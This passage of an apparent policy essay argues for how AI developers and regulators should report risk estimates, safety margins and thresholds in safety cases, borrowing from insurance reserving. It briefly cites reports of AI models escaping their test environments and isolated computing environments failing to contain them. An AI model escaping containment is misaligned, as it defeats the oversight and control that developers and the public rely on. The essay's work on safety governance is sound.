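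The same template does have blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date when the developer will reach the next risk tier, followed by the developer's assumptions and main uncertainties. A developer could use the same layout for the risk itself. METR's August 2025 version already allowed developers to report risk as a probability distribution, and quoted a sample limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

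A developer could word the margin clause more precisely, so that readers could dispute the size of the margin: "Our mean includes the improvements we expect after testing. We multiply it by three because our tests have missed capabilities before, and we cannot yet estimate how often this happens. We will review the factor after the hindsight test in June."

### Listing the caution that remains

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out to show that an AI assistant's expected harm stays below a threshold. Expected harm is a mean, but they support the claim with deliberately cautious steps. The testers who try to get around the safeguards should be more competent on average than the novices who might misuse the assistant. The tests of account bans and the model that converts test results into risk should both be conservative. The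 forecast for the next month also has to cover the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working.

Each step is reasonable, but together they give a figure above the mean, and nobody can tell how far above. A developer could find out by rerunning the calculation without each cautious assumption in turn, then without any of them. The final run is needed because adding the separate effects does not give their combined effect. If two assumptions each double the risk, removing either one lowers the result from 4 to 2, but removing both lowers it to 1, not 0.

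The list also has to give the direction of each effect. Clymer and colleagues calculate how much the assistant adds to the risk that would exist without it, so a high estimate of that existing risk makes the assistant look safer. An analyst who raises every figure to be cautious would make this one less conservative. Developers also measure added risk against different baselines, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, so the threshold has to specify which one to use.

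### Who sets the threshold?

Buhl and colleagues describe a division of labour in which the developer writes the safety case, an independent third party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. A board is separate from the analysts but shares their commercial interests. OpenAI (2025), for example, says one of its board committees can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

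A threshold set by a regulator would be harder to adjust for a launch date than one set by the developer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised security concerns months before the company's models escaped their test environments. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

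Some developers have no threshold to adjust. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company's policy included explicit risk scores but stated no limit on them, and found no evidence that the company had consulted the public or regulators about one. According to the OECD, experts at a meeting during the 2025 AI Action Summit stressed that thresholds involve value judgements, and wanted governments, developers and the public to help set them. Some doubted that AI, being so new, could have thresholds as precise as those in nuclear power. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

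The estimate needs a check too. Under OpenAI's guidelines for training its most advanced models, published in September 2026, the training team has to respond to an objection report in which another employee independently assesses the risk, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Senior reviewers can each veto the training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the company is still developing this practice.

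### Which figure should decide?

Suppose the developer in the example runs better tests of its safeguards, and the 95th percentile for the share of attempts that get past them falls from five times the median to twice the median. Later, the developer narrows the uncertainty in a second factor by the same amount. None of the medians change, and the threshold is 10 in 10,000.

| Figure (in 10,000 a year) | At first | After the safeguard tests | After narrowing a second factor |
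|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Mean with a threefold margin | 20 | 14 | 9.3 |
| 95th percentile of the total | 25 | 18 | 12 |
| Product of the four 95th percentiles | 625 | 250 | 100 |

At first only the mean passes, and with the threefold margin it is twice the threshold.

These rules give the developer different incentives to test. Under the stacked rule, two successful rounds of research still leave it ten times over the limit, so it might prefer to spend the money contesting the rule. With the threefold margin, the second round is enough for release. If the rule uses the mean alone, the developer has already passed, and more tests could only reverse that result.

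The improvement in the table is also partly luck, because revisions to an unbiased mean must average zero across the possible test results. If there were an even chance of a result as good as the one in the table, the other results would have to raise the mean to 9.0 in 10,000 on average. A developer therefore cannot expect testing to lower an unbiased mean.

The developer can expect testing to lower a margin that depends on the quality of the evidence, which is a good reason to have such a margin even though the mean already accounts for the spread. Australia's minimum margin for general insurers, half a standard deviation, would be one example. On the same curves, it would bring the total to 30 in 10,000 at first, 15 after the safeguard tests and 7.7 after the second round. This margin starts out stricter than the threefold margin and ends up more lenient. Its weakness is that the standard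 deviation of such a lopsided distribution depends heavily on the extreme values, where the developer has the least evidence.

The margin that raises the mean to the 95th percentile grows from a factor of 3.7 to 3.8 after the safeguard tests, because the mean falls faster than the percentile. The regulator should therefore not assume that a margin based on the distribution will shrink as a multiple of the mean when the evidence improves.

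### Choosing the factor

No data can show that three is the right factor, but reviewers can work out how much confidence in the developer's argument it implies. Suppose they think the yearly risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. A threefold margin then corresponds to about 85% confidence in the argument. If they can agree only that their confidence is between 80% and 90%, the factor should be between 2.4 and 3.7, and the regulator can choose 3.7 if underestimating the risk would be much worse than overestimating it.

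In life insurance, the size of a margin can depend on experience. Some insurers hedge, making trades that should offset their losses when markets move, and they must allow for the chance that hedging works less well than planned. Slides by the American Academy of Actuaries (2025) show that the appropriate allowance depends partly on how many months of experience the insurer has with its strategy and whether it has done robust mock testing. An AI regulator could similarly require a larger margin for a new kind of safeguard and reduce it as evidence from tests and use accumulates.

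### Changing it later

The developer and regulator should agree on the rule for changing the margin before they see the next estimate. Otherwise the developer in the example could cut the factor from 3 to 1.4 without learning anything new, and pass with a figure of 9.5 in 10,000.

American life actuaries must report significant changes in how they set margins each year and give their reasons, according to The Financial Reporter's *Reporting and Disclosure Requirements Under VM-31* (2017). Slides from another American Academy of Actuaries (2025) webinar show that state regulators also advise them to identify margins that they are watching more closely or have flagged for review because interest rates have changed. An AI developer could do the same for a margin that rests on an ageing test.

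The explanation should separate a fall caused by better evidence from one caused by lower exposure. For example, part of the fall in Manulife's provisions in 2022 came from a deal that passed some of its obligations to another company. The deal reduced the amount at risk, but it was not evidence that the earlier margin had been too large. An AI developer's total may likewise fall because the developer has withdrawn a model. To make the two reports comparable, the developer should recalculate the previous report's figure with the new margin.

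The developer could get data for the rule from the hindsight test by making 20 forecasts about events that happen often enough to count, such as how many attacks on its safeguards succeed or how long its staff take to close a loophole. If its ranges are right, about one result in 20 should exceed the forecast's 95th percentile. If the forecasts are also independent, four or more would exceed it by chance only about 1.6% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to correct the estimates and raise the margin.

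Passing the test would be weaker evidence. A developer whose results exceed the 95th percentile twice as often as they should would still have three or fewer misses 87% of the time. The reviewer should therefore combine results over several years before lowering the margin much. The developer could try to avoid misses by making its ranges very wide, but if it has to use the same ranges in its risk model, widening them will usually raise the mean and make the threshold harder to meet.

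Someone independent has to do the checking. The outside assessors described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* might be suitable, because their arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

### Counting caution once

Even when everything is reported together, the regulator and the developer can allow for the same doubt twice. Suppose the regulator would tolerate a risk of 30 in 10,000 but sets the threshold at 10 because it expects developers' estimates to be up to three times too low. If the developer then multiplies its mean by three for the same reason, the two allowances make the test nine times as strict as the tolerable risk requires. The figure of 20 in 10,000 fails this test, although it already includes the intended allowance and is below 30.

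The regulator can prevent this by publishing the tolerable risk and any margin for error separately. Judgements about how bad the harm would be, or how much the public dislikes large disasters, belong in the tolerable risk. Doubt about the estimate belongs in the margin, except for any part the developer can quantify and include in the mean. It makes little difference whether the regulator divides the threshold by three or the developer multiplies the mean by three, as long as only one of them does it.

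Caution left in the inputs also counts toward the margin. If a developer has to keep one pessimistic assumption that raises its mean estimate by 25%, an explicit factor of 2.4 brings the total margin to a factor of three.

Capability labels can also be conservative. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating a model as over a capability threshold when the company could not rule that out, and counts this as a safety margin. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but if an analyst then enters the dangerous capability into a risk model as a fact, the result is no longer a best estimate, and adding a further margin would count the same doubt twice. The analyst should instead enter the probability that the AI model has the capability.

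### When the margin is not enough

A developer has no equivalent of an insurer's capital, but it can limit how long people are exposed if the risk turns out to be higher than estimated. Suppose the true risk in the example is 1 in 100 a year, about five times the figure with the margin. If the developer notices and withdraws the model after a month, people have faced a risk of about 1 in 1,200 instead of 1 in 100 over a full year.

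This only works if the warning comes before the catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep testing its safeguards after release and to repair them or restrict access before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. They allow a month for this, as a placeholder for however long the developer conservatively expects to need. The developer has to be sure the risk would remain acceptable during that month even if the safeguards failed at the start.

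Staged release lets the developer learn while fewer people have access. METR's template suggests starting with vetted users and expanding as monitoring results come in. It also commits the developer to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model whose risk becomes unacceptable. These measures are much less useful if the first users can copy the model's weights.

Like capital, the response has to be ready beforehand. OpenAI's training guidelines call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, and for a plan to pause all related runs if somebody finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and strengthened its monitoring after an incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a platform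 for sharing AI models. Isolated computing environments alone had failed to contain the models, so the pause could limit further harm but came too late to stop them from getting out.

A developer must not count the same response twice. If its mean risk estimate already assumes that it will withdraw a dangerous model within a month, it cannot also present withdrawal as protection against an error in that estimate. It should report the risk with and without the response, along with the results of any drills.

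### Objections to the format

A page of figures can make guesses look like measurements. The experts at the AI Action Summit raised a related worry, that numbers can hide the value judgements behind a threshold. Rounding helps a little, so a real report should give the mean as 7 in 10,000, since a second digit would be meaningless. The list of assumptions helps more, because a reader who sees that correlation could raise the mean from 7 to 120 in 10,000 is unlikely to think the developer has measured it precisely. If the developer cannot defend any distribution, it should report that it has no usable estimate, and the regulator should decide on other grounds.

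Some readers will still quote the lowest number. A headline could accurately state that the developer's best estimate was below the legal limit, even though the model had failed. Putting the decision and the figure that includes the margin first would make this less likely, but not impossible. Hiding the best estimate would be worse, because regulators need it to compare risks and to notice when it is rising.

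If the margin is visible, companies can also bargain over it, as insurers did when they campaigned to have theirs cut. The regulator could set a minimum factor and apply any reduction only to models that have not yet begun testing, so that nobody can change the margin to get a particular model launched. Companies may still persuade the government to lower the minimum, but the public would at least see it happen.

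The format is hardest to apply where developers use only a few broad ratings. On a scale where each step covers a factor of ten, a threefold margin moves a risk of 7 in 10,000 up a step but leaves a risk of 2 in 10,000 on the same step. The developer should apply the margin before converting the number into a rating. If it has no number, it can separately report the rating it believes is accurate and the rating it acts on.

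OpenAI's recent decisions show why it is useful to report both. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that in December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September 2026, after gathering more evidence, the company moved Astra from possibly Critical in cybersecurity to Critical. A developer in that position might first report "60% below Critical, 40% Critical; treated as Critical" and later "5% below Critical, 95% Critical; treated as Critical" (the percentages are invented). The safeguards would be the same both times, but readers could see that the developer first treated the model as Critical out of caution and later because the evidence showed it probably was.
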